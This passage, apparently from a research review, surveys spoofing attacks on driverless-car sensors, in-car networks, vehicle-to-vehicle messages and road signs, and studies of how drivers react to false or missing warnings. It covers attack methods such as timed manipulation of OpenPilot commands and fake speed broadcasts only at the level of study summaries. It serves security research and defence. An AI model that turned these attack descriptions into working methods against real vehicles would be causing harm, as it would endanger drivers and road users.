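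They chose a single object because they considered it "almost mission impossible" to launch separate, synchronised attacks on all three sensors. Their objection to radar transmitters, that such attacks need a cable or stationary equipment, is partly out of date, because mmSpoof needed no synchronisation with the radar and MadRadar worked with both cars moving. Attacking three sensors at once would still be difficult.

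Hiding a vehicle this way is a greater threat to a driverless car than to an attentive driver, who would see both the vehicle and the drones.

Sometimes a false signal to one sensor is enough, provided it does not contradict the others. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes such an attack on lidar. A camera measures direction much better than distance, so a box around a car in the image corresponds to a long, widening region of space (a frustum). False lidar points elsewhere in that region still fall inside the box, so the software can place a real car at the wrong distance. The attack worked on six types of detection software, including some that combined camera and lidar, and three specialised defences failed to detect it.

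### What exists for radar and camera together

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five research programs that combine camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances. The researchers altered recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. They either blurred or distorted the camera images or changed the radar data by falsifying distances, adding points or removing them. They never altered the data from both sensors at once.

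Camera attacks did far more damage. The table shows the results for CRN, one of the object detection programs. Its score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Change to the data | Normal score | Score under attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong vertical blur in the camera image | 0.473 | 0.354 | 25% |
| False radar distances, with errors of 200% | 0.575 | 0.530 | 8% |
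| False radar points, equal to 50% of the real ones | 0.575 | 0.537 | 7% |
| 70% of radar points missing | 0.575 | 0.559 | 3% |

The normal score differed between the camera and radar tests, so the percentages give a fairer comparison than the scores. The distance programs followed the same pattern. Mild vertical blur raised the mean error of the worst-affected program to 3.5 times its normal value, while no radar attack raised any program's mean error by more than about 21 percent.

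Zhou, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the object detection programs use radar. A camera image is dense with information, while radar supplies relatively few points. The programs commonly find possible objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match one.

This design gives an attacker a reason to spoof the camera and radar together. The software might discard a false radar vehicle that matches nothing in the camera image, but accept it if a false image of a vehicle appeared in the same place. The experiment cannot confirm this, because its attack was meant to reduce overall accuracy, not to create a particular object. A production system that relies more heavily on radar might also behave differently.

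In the closest physical test, Zhu and colleagues deceived radar, camera and lidar together. They hid a real vehicle rather than creating a phantom one.

### How errors spread through the car

According to the 2025 review by Zhang and colleagues, an error affects the car's movement only if it is precise, lasting and close enough to the car. Software later in the processing chain can also make the error worse.

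They illustrated three ways in which a modest error can spread, using nuScenes recordings and research software:

- They switched the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking software dropped the car's track and started a new one, which had too little history for a prediction of the vehicle's path.
- They delayed the lidar data by one second. The fused result then missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead.
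- They shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. The prediction software then wrongly expected another vehicle to accelerate towards the car.

Each is a single demonstration, so there are no success rates. An attacker who delays one sensor's data would not have to invent a convincing object, because correct data becomes misleading when the software combines it with newer data from another sensor.

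An error may also pass through every step without causing a crash. Zhang and colleagues find that misread signs lead to braking or collisions only in carefully chosen situations. A false speed limit may have no effect beyond changing the driver's display.

Most attack studies do not address these questions. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues examined, only four were originally tested against sensor fusion. The review lists 12 attacks that researchers have largely overlooked, including coordinated attacks on camera and lidar, and on satellite positioning and motion sensors. None of the 12 specifically targets radar and a camera together.

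Khan, Islam and Hasan found a similar gap in their review of 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025. Seven covered attacks on systems with sensor fusion, and some of those attacks deceived only one sensor. Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests. The reviewers attribute the gap to the cost of synchronised equipment, the difficulty of getting access to manufacturers' fusion software, and a common assumption that fusion is secure because it has several inputs.

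### Attacks timed to the driving situation

An attacker with access to the car's software can use the sensors' correct readings to choose when to attack. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues tested this on OpenPilot in the CARLA simulator in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022). Their program read the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead, then altered the commands for acceleration, braking or steering without falsifying any sensor signal.

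The program waited until a particular command would be dangerous. If the car was close behind a slower vehicle, the program made it accelerate. If the road ahead was clear, it made the car brake. If the car was already near the edge of its lane, it steered towards that edge. It kept every command within OpenPilot's safety limits so that the change would be hard to notice.

The attack caused a hazard in 1,201 of 1,440 simulations, or 83.4 percent. In this study, a hazard meant following too closely, stopping for no reason or leaving the lane. About half of the hazards ended in a collision. The system gave no warning in 1,197 of the hazards, or 99.7 percent.

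| Timing of the attack | Simulations | Hazards | Hazards without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and duration chosen from the situation | 1,440 | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| Random start, lasting 2.5 seconds | 1,440 | 53.5% | 32.9% |
| Random start, lasting 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | 14,400 | 39.8% | 21.4% |
| Start chosen from the situation, lasting 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | 1,440 | 26.9% | 15.9% |

*The last column gives the share of all simulations.*

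The table suggests that how long an attack lasted mattered more than when it started, although the paper emphasises the timing. Among attacks that lasted a random time of up to 2.5 seconds, those with a carefully chosen start caused fewer hazards than those that began at random.

The forward collision warning never activated during the situation-timed attacks because OpenPilot's warning depended on how hard the system was braking, and the attacks kept the braking command below the threshold. A warning based directly on time to collision, as in the earlier example, might have sounded.

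The figure for missing warnings also depends on the study's choice to leave out automatic emergency braking and on how it simulated the driver. The simulated driver, much like the one in the later cruise control tests, took 2.5 seconds to react to a warning or a clear anomaly. The attack stayed within the limits that defined an anomaly, so this driver prevented only one hazard. A real driver might notice the car drifting out of its lane or getting too close to the vehicle ahead.

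Steering attacks allowed less time to react. Attacks that steered the car to the right caused a hazard in every run, after 1.4 seconds on average, while those that steered it to the left did so in only 37.5 percent of runs. The results differed because the car was close to the right-hand guardrail on a left-hand bend, so the overall rate of 83.4 percent depends partly on the simulated road.

In separate runs without the careful limits on commands, the driver model prevented 511 hazards, but its interventions led to 228 new ones. In some cases the car could stop in its lane, where a following vehicle might hit it.

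### Flaws in the in-car network

The parts of a car exchange sensor readings, commands and alerts over internal networks. Many cars use the controller area network (CAN), and manufacturers are expected to adopt a faster version called CAN XL. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven previously unknown flaws in the new standard. CAN XL's core rules for sending messages and handling errors also keep every known weakness of the older versions.

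An attacker who controls one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages, disconnect other computers or send different information to different systems. In principle, the dashboard could receive one distance to the vehicle ahead and the braking system another. If the radar and camera results both crossed the same network, the attacker could also falsify them together without aiming anything at either sensor.

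The researchers confirmed the flaws in commercial CAN XL hardware and demonstrated attacks on a physical test setup that imitates a car's network. They did not show a false warning in a complete car. To exploit the flaws, an attacker must already have taken over one of the car's computers by other means.

Few production cars use CAN XL yet, which makes the standard easier to correct. Georgia Tech reports that one company has released a fix.

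### False messages from other vehicles

Connected vehicles can broadcast their position, speed and heading, report objects their sensors detect, and warn others of hazards such as emergency braking. A receiving car can use these messages to warn its driver about something its own sensors cannot yet detect. This also makes the car vulnerable to false messages, because it may have nothing to check them against.

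A digital signature can confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the content is true. An authorised vehicle under an attacker's control could still report a false speed.

In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated 76 types of false message in traffic of 1,870 vehicles. The attackers controlled 374 vehicles, and 150 others changed their speed in response to messages. The researchers ran an hour of traffic without attacks, an hour with each of nine groups of attacks, and an hour with all nine groups together.

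| Attacks in the simulation | Collisions | Collisions involving a car that was following a command based on a false message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| False speed and motion | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| False position | 74 | 1 |
| False emergency braking and intersection data | 60 | 1 |
| All nine groups | 66 | 7 |

Only the result for false speeds clearly stands out. The researchers ran each case only once, and if collisions occurred independently, a count of 66 would typically vary by about 8 from run to run.

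In one collision, a stationary vehicle falsely reported that it was moving at 46 metres per second, over 100 mph. The car behind it accelerated from almost a standstill and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 metres per second.

Combining all the attacks caused no more collisions than having no attacks. The number of attackers stayed the same, so they were spread across 76 types of attack and fewer of them reported false speeds. The result therefore does not show that the attacks cancelled one another out. Near misses, counted as encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, still rose from 794 without attacks to 859.

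A false message can also affect a driver who never receives it. In one sequence, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. Car A started to move in response and broadcast its real movement. Car B received Car A's message less than a second after the false report and also started to move. Car A's message was genuine and accurate, so checking it for forgery or errors would not have protected Car B.

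These results apply to automated reactions under conditions that favoured the attacker. Gaber and colleagues switched off message security and disabled the simulator's normal check on safe following speed while a car was carrying out a message-based command. A real car's radar or driver would probably have detected the stationary vehicle ahead.

In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) assumed that an attacker had compromised both the radio messages and the car's own sensors. They simulated nine automated vehicles following one another in a single lane. Each vehicle calculated its own safe acceleration with respect to each of up to three vehicles ahead and used the lowest value.

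Under this rule, one false report of a close or slow vehicle is enough to make a car slow down. An attacker who wants the car to speed up must falsify the data about all the vehicles it follows. When the fifth car received false data that placed the three vehicles ahead of it 80 metres farther away than they were, it hit the fourth car 53 seconds after the attack began. False data showing those vehicles at a tenth of their real speed caused only a delay.

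The researchers also attacked three cars at once, which caused two collisions, one of them within five seconds. They conclude that attacks on several vehicles are more severe. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the three-car attack forced one car to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, well above the model's normal maximum of 0.73.

### False traffic-signal data

Connected traffic lights can broadcast their current colour and the time until it changes, which a car can use to warn of a red light or recommend a speed. An attacker faking these broadcasts would need control of the traffic light's equipment, or a transmitter and any credentials that the receiving cars require.

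Suppose a car is 150 metres from a green light and travelling at 50 km/h, so it will arrive in about 11 seconds. The light will stay green for 6 more seconds, but the car receives a false message that puts the remaining time at 12 seconds. The car might advise the driver to keep going, and it would reach the junction about 5 seconds after the green ended.

A driver who can see the light will usually notice the conflict. The false message is more dangerous if a lorry blocks the light from view or the driver watches the display instead of the junction. The two simulations of vehicle messages did not include traffic-signal data, so they provide no evidence of how often such a message would cause a collision.

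### An illustration: three false alerts at once

In a hypothetical attack, a driver is travelling at 60 mph in the middle lane of a motorway at night. The speed limit shown on the dashboard changes from 60 to 30, and a speed alert sounds. A second later, a forward collision warning sounds for a figure that appears briefly on the road. The driver considers changing lanes, but the blind-spot light in the mirror is on.

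Together, the alerts make the driver more likely to brake hard and stay in the lane. The main danger is a real vehicle close behind. At 60 mph the car covers 27 metres every second, so the driver has little time to check each alert.

| False alert | What the attacker would need | What researchers have demonstrated | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 30 | A false sign in the camera's view | A wrong limit on a Mobileye unit in a moving car | The same attack on a current car at motorway speed |
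| Phantom hazard | A false image, and possibly a matching radar signal | A Tesla slowing for a projected figure at low speed | A matching phantom on radar and camera |
| Blind-spot warning | A false radar object at the right distance and angle | False objects on forward-facing, development or simulated radars | A false warning from a production blind-spot system |
| All three together | Alerts that arrive within the same few seconds | None of the studies described here | The timing and the driver's response |

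This attack may need less precision than the camera and lidar phantom, whose two signals had to match because the software combined them into one object. A speed limit, a hazard ahead and a vehicle in the next lane are separate facts, and the car may not compare them. The attacker could also show the false sign early, since the number may stay on the display.

By the same arithmetic as for two sensors, three separate attacks would all succeed in only one attempt out of eight. An attacker who already controlled the in-car network might avoid this problem by sending the three false alerts as messages. The Georgia Tech experiments support one part of this method, replacing messages, but they used a type of network that few cars have yet.

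## How drivers judge warnings that are wrong or disagree

A false alert can affect a driver long after the attack that caused it, because people learn from experience how much attention a warning deserves. Drivers who have had many false alarms may respond slowly to a real hazard, while those whose system has always been right may brake for an obstacle that isn't there or change lanes without looking. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on ordinary false alarms and missed alerts, not attacks, but it is still relevant because drivers usually can't tell a spoofed alert from a faulty one.

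### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

People depend on a warning system in two ways. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds, for example by braking after a forward collision warning. Reliance is the tendency to do nothing while no alert sounds, for example by skipping the glance over the shoulder because the blind-spot light is off. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the relation between reliance and compliance*, tested whether the two behaviours are separate. In theory they are, because compliance depends on how often the alerts are true, and reliance on how often the road is clear when the system is silent.

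False alarms should then weaken compliance, and missed alerts should weaken reliance. Experiments with simulated drones produced this pattern. Operators whose automated aid raised many false alarms handled system failures worse. Those whose aid missed many failures did worse at their other tasks, probably because they spent time checking for failures themselves.

Other experiments found more overlap between the effects of false alarms and misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. In some tests of that question, false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses weakened only reliance. In another, each type of error weakened both behaviours, but false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance. False alarms may do more damage to people's trust in the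 whole system because people nearly always notice them, whereas they notice a missed alert only if they detect the hazard themselves. The people in these experiments were monitoring or searching displays, so the results are only indirect evidence about drivers.

A spoofed alert works best on a driver who readily acts on warnings, and a suppressed alert works best on one who assumes there is no danger unless the system warns of it. A dependable system encourages both habits, so its users may be the easiest to mislead the first time.

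### Why most alerts can be false

A warning system can be quite accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because hazards are rare. Suppose that a hazard occurs in 1 of every 1,000 short intervals of driving. The system detects 95 percent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the intervals without one. The share of alerts that are true is

true share = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

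where p is the share of intervals with a hazard, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. With these numbers, it is

(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

About 9 percent of the alerts are true. If an attacker raises the false alarm rate to 5 percent, that share falls to about 2 percent. The table gives the results for 100,000 intervals, including those for a different attack that suppresses alerts and cuts the detection rate to 50 percent.

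| | No attack | Extra false alarms | Suppressed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 95 | 95 | 50 |
| False alarms | 999 | 4,995 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 8.7% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Missed hazards | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Silent intervals that contain a hazard | 1 in 19,800 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If each interval lasted ten seconds, false alarms would rise from between three and four an hour to about 18, and the driver would soon notice. Suppressed alerts would be much harder to notice. The system would miss ten times as many hazards, but only 1 in every 2,000 silent intervals would contain one.

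For even half the alerts in the example to be true, the manufacturer would have to cut the false alarm rate to below 0.1 percent. The example's numbers are only an illustration, but real warnings have the same problem. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) cite data from everyday driving showing that few collision warnings precede a near-collision.

An attacker can raise the false alarm rate only during the attack. A roadside transmitter that reaches a car for a few seconds would hardly change the driver's long-term experience of the system, so its harm depends on how many false alarms it takes to change a driver's behaviour.

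### How many false alarms it takes

A single false alarm may be enough to change how drivers respond to later warnings, according to *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, 2023). The study tested 110 drivers in a simulator on a busy three-lane motorway, with cruise control set to 120 km/h. At three points in a half-hour drive, a police car or ambulance could come up behind in the left lane. Some drivers received an alert in the car 15 seconds before the vehicle was due to overtake, and a control group received none. In other groups, one or two of the alerts were false, and no emergency vehicle came.

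Drivers who received true alerts moved over sooner, an average of 17.5 seconds after the vehicle came into view, compared with 21.1 seconds in the control group. By the third event, drivers who had received only true alerts took 14.2 seconds, while those who had received at least one false alert took 18.3 seconds. The difference between drivers who had received one false alert (17.6 seconds) and those who had received two (19.8 seconds) was not statistically significant. False alerts also had no significant effect at the second event, when some drivers had received one.

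Lost trust may not explain the whole four-second difference, because drivers who received false alerts also had less practice at moving over. Drivers moved over faster with each emergency vehicle they met, even in the control group, but no vehicle came after a false alert. By the third event, drivers with only true alerts had already moved over twice, while those with two false alerts had not yet done so.

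Song and Wolfe measured the effect of false alarms more directly, but without driving. Their volunteers watched dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds and pressed a key when they detected a hazard. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers indicated whether it was on the left or the right. In one block of trials, three quick beeps accompanied 80 percent of the clips. The beeps shortened response times even when they came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared. Beeps half a second before the hazard shortened them most, by about 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 12 metres. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent.

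Outside the laboratory, an earlier alert is more likely to be false because the danger may disappear before reaching the driver, as *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out.

In Song and Wolfe's second experiment, with 48 drivers, only half the clips contained a hazard, so some beeps were false alarms. For one group of drivers, 80 of 100 beeps were true. For the other, 50 were, so the beeps were useless as a guide. The beeps did not make either group significantly faster or more accurate at detecting hazards. A statistical comparison favoured "no effect" on response time over an effect by about 12 to 1.

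The better group's result is striking because its beeps were far more trustworthy than the alerts in the base-rate example. However, the second experiment also halved the share of clips with a hazard, so false alarms may not be the only reason the benefit disappeared. Drivers also found 93 percent of the hazards, which left little room for a beep to help, though a tired or distracted driver might gain more.

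Other studies found greater tolerance:

- Song and Wolfe cite simulator experiments in which warnings still shortened braking times with false alarm rates above 20 percent.
- Weibull and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers aged 18 to 24 changed their behaviour only when more than 60 percent of collision warnings were false. Drivers over 60 did not change theirs at all.
- They also cite data from ordinary driving, which showed no significant change while between 60 and 95 percent of warnings were correct.

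Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter as well as the percentage. Several earlier experiments exposed each person to eight or fewer false alarms, while theirs used at least 20. A driver would hear that many in less than six hours at the rate in the base-rate example.

The apparent cause of a warning may also affect how drivers judge it. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* describes an earlier experiment with 80 drivers in which false warnings made the system less effective and less acceptable. Drivers accepted unnecessary warnings more readily when they could understand the cause. By that logic, a false warning caused by an invisible radar signal should damage trust more than one caused by a sign the driver can see.

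Reduced trust could protect a driver in some attacks. In one study that Song and Wolfe cite, people who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a critical hazard. An attacker who wants a driver to assume that no warning means no hazard would therefore have a reason to avoid causing false alarms first.

### What drivers stop checking

Short experiments can miss the effects of reliance, which may take months to develop. In Song and Wolfe's first experiment, one in five clips in the block with beeps showed a hazard but had no beep. Drivers responded to these clips about as fast as they did in a separate block without beeps. They evidently kept looking for hazards themselves, but that was their only task.

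For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australians aged 19 to 78 about the systems in their cars. Some who trusted the blind-spot warning said they no longer glanced over their shoulder. One did the same in cars without the system: "if I'm not seeing the signal, I'm assuming that there's nothing there". Another driver, used to parking sensors, nearly hit a pole in a car that had none.

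These accounts resemble what would happen if an attacker suppressed a warning. The driver expects an alert, none comes, and the usual check is missing. A driver who borrows an older car can at least find out that it has no sensors, but the victim of an attack has no similar way to learn that the warning was suppressed.

Another driver in the same study said they did not follow the speed warning at 100 km/h, and one turned the warning off because the beeping was annoying. Speed alerts, whether false or true, might have little effect on such drivers. Some drivers adapted more safely by keeping a longer gap so that the forward collision warning would not sound. The interviews show that these habits exist, but not how common they are or how often they lead to crashes.

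The largest source of evidence on long-term habits covers 195,743 vehicles sold in 2018 and 2019. Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, a business school's summary of research by Ashish Agarwal, Cenying Yang and Prabhudev Konana, describes how they used data from the cars' own sensors. They compared cars that had certain warnings with cars that had no driver assistance:

| Warnings | Hard braking per day | Speeding per day | Change in speeding for each extra month |
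|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot detection | 6.76% less | 9.34% less | 0.40% less |
| Lane departure and forward collision | 5.65% more | 5.34% more | 0.32% more |

Agarwal suggests that the urgency of the warnings explains the difference. A collision warning calls for an immediate, automatic reaction, so the driver learns little from it. A blind-spot light allows time to think, so the driver may learn to be more careful. This explanation is an interpretation, because the sensors recorded speed and braking but not what drivers were thinking.

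The study provides limited evidence about false warnings, for three reasons. The researchers do not report which warnings were true, so the data can't show how drivers respond to a wrong one. They allowed for differences in vehicles and drivers' backgrounds, but people who choose cars with these systems may still drive differently from those who don't. Hard braking is also an ambiguous measure, because it may be the right response to a collision warning.

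More speeding would still make a suppressed alert more dangerous, since it leaves the driver less time. But drivers would not necessarily be safer without the warnings. Song and Wolfe cite studies of police-reported collisions in which cars with forward collision warning crashed less often. They also cite a road study in which these warnings made drivers respond faster to short gaps, even though they tended to follow more closely.

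### When a warning contradicts what the driver sees

A driver who gets a warning but sees no hazard has to decide which to believe. Song and Wolfe played false beeps during clips in which nothing dangerous happened. The beeps did not make drivers significantly more likely to report a hazard, so people generally believed what they saw.

The experiments in *Dynamic Vibrotactile Signals for Forward Collision Avoidance Warning Systems* used warnings delivered as vibrations on the body and had a different result. After each warning, participants had to check whether the object ahead was getting closer and brake if it was, but they often braked when it was not. The paper suggests that they had become used to reliable warnings and to repeating one simple response.

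Time pressure may also explain the difference. Song and Wolfe's drivers could report that a clip was safe only after it had ended, so they had the whole clip to check. A driver who hears a collision warning in traffic doesn't have that time and may brake before looking properly. If so, the first false collision warning from a trusted system could be more dangerous than later ones.

#### A blind-spot light and an empty mirror

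A blind-spot warning may be correct even when the mirror is empty, because the system covers an area that the mirrors may not show. The driver has to look over their shoulder to find out. Until then, the safest choice is to stay in the lane, which usually delays them by only a few seconds. A false warning is more serious if the driver needs the next lane to avoid something ahead.

#### Two alerts at once

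Two alerts can be much more convincing than one. Suppose the car has two independent systems that watch for the same hazard, each with the accuracy in the base-rate example. Both detect a real hazard about 90 percent of the time, but both raise a false alarm in only 1 of every 10,000 intervals without one. When both sound together, the chance that the hazard is real rises from 9 percent to about 90 percent:

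(0.001 × 0.95²) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95² + 0.999 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.90

Drivers therefore act sensibly when they take two matching alerts seriously. But the calculation assumes that the two systems err independently, which is not true when an attacker triggers both together. If an attacker did this in 1 percent of the intervals without a hazard, the chance that a pair of alerts was true would fall back to about 8 percent. The driver could not detect the change from the alerts alone.

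Two alerts about different hazards, like those in the earlier motorway example, do not confirm each other in this way.

#### A dashboard and a roadside sign

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Lane-Change Response to Infrastructure Warning About Lane Closure* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which 96 people drove towards an incident that blocked the right-hand lane. They received a message from an electronic sign above the road, a dashboard alert, or both. The message was either "Traffic Incident Ahead Slow Down" or "Traffic Incident Ahead Right Lane Closed". Half the drivers had a simulated Level 3 system.

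When the sign and the dashboard alert were both active, they always carried the same message, so the experiment can't show which one a driver would believe if they disagreed. Drivers who had both took longer to change lanes and steered more steadily than drivers who had only the sign. They also tended to merge ahead of a group of other vehicles, which may indicate more aggressive driving. The dashboard alert had no clear effect by itself.

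The eye-tracking results are more relevant to a false speed limit. Only 35 of the 96 drivers looked at the overhead sign as they approached it, although 49 later said they had noticed it. The sign was blank for the 32 drivers who received only the dashboard alert, so at least 29 of the 64 drivers with a message on the sign did not look at it. By contrast, 94 of the 96 looked at the instrument display at some point during the approach and lane change.

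A driver has to read both the dashboard and the roadside sign to notice that they disagree. These figures are for overhead messages rather than speed limit signs, so they can't predict how many people would miss a wrong limit, but they suggest that many drivers would not have the correct number in mind when the false one appeared. The risk is probably greatest for drivers who depend on the alert instead of checking. One driver in the Australian interviews said that with a speed warning, "you don't need to check something else".

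None of the experiments described here showed drivers two displays that contradicted each other. The conclusions about mirrors, paired alerts and speed limits are therefore based partly on evidence about trust and attention and partly on reasoning about what the driver could check.

### Whether people recognise a deceived system

Drivers might handle a wrong warning better if they realised that something had misled the car. Zhang, Chen and Xiong tested this in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023), using an online survey of 100 US car owners. Participants compared normal and altered pictures of a stop sign and a road surface. The altered sign had a pattern designed to confuse image-recognition software, and the altered road had a patch that looked like dirt.

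People could see the alterations. They gave the altered pictures lower ratings when asked whether the image showed a stop sign or clear lane lines. They also expected the software to do worse than a human. Yet their average ratings for the software stayed above the midpoint of the scale, so they still leaned towards expecting it to recognise the altered sign and lane lines. They were especially overconfident about the road patch.

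Each participant then watched an 11-second video of a simulated car under attack. In one video, the road patch made the car swerve into an oncoming truck. In the other, the car failed to recognise the stop sign and drove past the stopping point. Participants generally did not believe that either event was an attack. Of the 43 who watched the crash, 28 blamed an error or confusion in the software, and several thought the patch was ice. Of the 57 who watched the stop sign video, 54 said the car had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned that somebody had tampered with it.

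The participants also said what information they would need to take over safely. An answer could count in more than one row:

| Information wanted | Road patch video (43 people) | Stop sign video (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An alert | 34 (79%) | 19 (33%) |
| The reasons for the system's decisions | 20 (47%) | 11 (19%) |
| An explanation of its errors | 18 (42%) | 8 (14%) |
| A request to take over | 11 (26%) | Not reported |
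| A message about the stop sign | Not applicable | 20 (35%) |

When an attack succeeds, the car may be unable to provide most of this. The system would have to detect its own error to warn the driver, but the attack works because the software treats the false result as normal. A display of what the car has recognised would avoid this problem, because an attentive driver could notice if the screen showed no stop sign while one stood at the roadside.

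The survey is better evidence about people's beliefs than about their driving, because participants looked at pictures and short videos and had no control over the car. The clean and altered road pictures also differed in other ways, such as the size of a truck. Zhang, Chen and Xiong add that the size and angle of the stop sign may have made the tampering hard to see in the video.

In a 2025 conference poster, *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues studied this question in a driving simulator. They varied the type of attack, the reliability of a Level 3 system and whether the system gave explanations. In their preliminary results, the benefit of explanations appeared to depend on the type of attack. It is too early to say which explanations help, or how much.

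A driver may also fail to notice what has misled the car. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) describes an attack in which sunlight shines through slots in a roadside canopy and makes bright stripes within its shadow. Lane-detection software mistakes the stripes for lane markings. In a controlled outdoor test, the stripes made a Honda Civic running OpenPilot steer into cardboard barriers.

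The researchers showed simulated driving videos to 60 licensed drivers to test whether they would notice the stripes. They told participants that the study was about different weather conditions and asked them to press the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. Participants missed the stripes in 85 percent of trials on a wet road and 80 percent on a clear day. The paper's summary gives a combined figure of 83.6 percent.

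In clear-weather control videos without the stripes, participants reported something abnormal in 14 percent of trials. With the stripes, they did so in 20 percent, only six percentage points more, so some of the apparent detections may have been reactions to something else. The stripes were evidently hard to tell from ordinary sunlight.

The test was easy in some respects, because there was no traffic to distract the participants and the car moved at only 5 to 6 mph in the attack videos. But the videos imitated driving poorly, because the participants were not steering and faced no danger. The test measured whether they noticed the pattern on the road, not how soon a driver would react to a car leaving its lane.

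A driver can respond safely to an attack without identifying it. For example, someone who sees an empty road can reject a collision warning without knowing why it sounded. What the driver believes caused the warning matters more afterwards, because a driver who blames a faulty system may ignore its next warning, even if the attack has ended and the system is working normally again.

### Fake messages on road signs

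Hacked electronic road signs deceive drivers directly rather than through the car's sensors. *Choice of speed under compromised Dynamic Message Signs*, by Kelarestaghi, Ermagun and colleagues, cites a review of real attacks on more than two dozen such signs in the United States.

A survey published in 2020 asked 4,302 licensed drivers how they would respond to four messages on a highway with a 60 mph limit. More than 70 percent said they would slow down for "Road Closure Due to Police Activity", and the response to "Heavy Traffic due to accident" was similar. About half said they would ignore "Zombies ahead run!" and "Read The News Today, Oh Boy!" People who trusted electronic signs were more likely to say they would follow the fake messages.

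The survey suggests that a plausible message would influence far more drivers than a joke would. If only some of them braked, the differences in speed could cause a collision. The survey does not measure how well people detect a hacked sign, because the realistic messages gave respondents no reason for suspicion and slowing down for a reported road closure is a sensible response.

*Speed up to Hit the Worker* (Ermagun, Kelarestaghi and colleagues, 2020), a paper on fake messages at roadworks, also used answers from 4,302 people. The two papers share several researchers and probably the same respondents, so they do not independently confirm each other. Drivers who had seen a fake message before were less likely to say that they would speed up in response to one. Experience may have made them more sceptical, but cautious drivers might also be more likely to remember such signs.

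Both papers report stated intentions, which can differ greatly from behaviour on the road. In the Federal Highway Administration experiment, 95 of the 96 drivers said they typically trust overhead electronic signs, although only 35 had looked at the one in front of them. The message telling drivers to slow down had no more effect on their average speed than the one about the closed lane.

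## What drivers do when a cyberattack is staged

When researchers stage a cyberattack on the car someone is driving, most drivers notice that something is wrong, but many keep driving unless someone has told them beforehand what to do. The evidence comes mainly from four experiments, three in simulators and one on a public road. Most of the staged attacks altered the car's displays or took over its controls, so they provide only indirect evidence of how drivers respond to false alerts from radar and cameras.

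### Ten drivers in 2019

Zhang, Petit and Roberts surprised ten people in a driving simulator with three attacks (*A Simulator Study on Drivers’ Response and Perception Towards Vehicle Cyberattacks*, 2019). According to Aliebrahimi (*Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, 2022), the attacks were a horn that sounded with no other vehicle on the road, a check engine light, and a loss of control over the car.

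Participants recognised the problem and acted on it when they could clearly see and hear its effects. But even those who knew something was happening could misjudge it. They knew little about cyberattacks on vehicles and thought they were unlikely to experience one. They wanted the car to alert them through a combination of sight, sound and touch, with information on what had happened and what to do.

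Five of the ten drivers in the study pulled over when the check engine light came on. With so few participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. The study is more useful as groundwork for the training and warning messages that the team later developed using interviews and design sessions.

### False sirens, dashboard lights and forced lane changes

Three papers describe a single experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that tested the training and messages. All three use data from the same 32 people and the same drives. Parker, Zhang and colleagues recorded what drivers did with their hands, feet and eyes in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (2022). Zhang, Wang and colleagues related the responses to personality and driving habits in *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks* (2023). Wang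 and colleagues (2024) analysed speed and braking.

Each participant drove four times around a rural loop with a 35 mph limit. Nothing unusual happened on the first drive. The other three each contained one attack, always in the same order and at the same place.

| Attack | What happened | Message to drivers in the warning groups |
|---|---|---|
| False siren | A siren sounded with no emergency vehicle nearby | "Your comfort and convenience might be impacted. Distraction might be caused" |
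| False dashboard lights | After a beep, the check engine and airbag lights went on and off | The same message |
| Forced lane changes | The experimenter took control and made the car weave between lanes | "Your safety is compromised. Slow down and prepare to pull over" |

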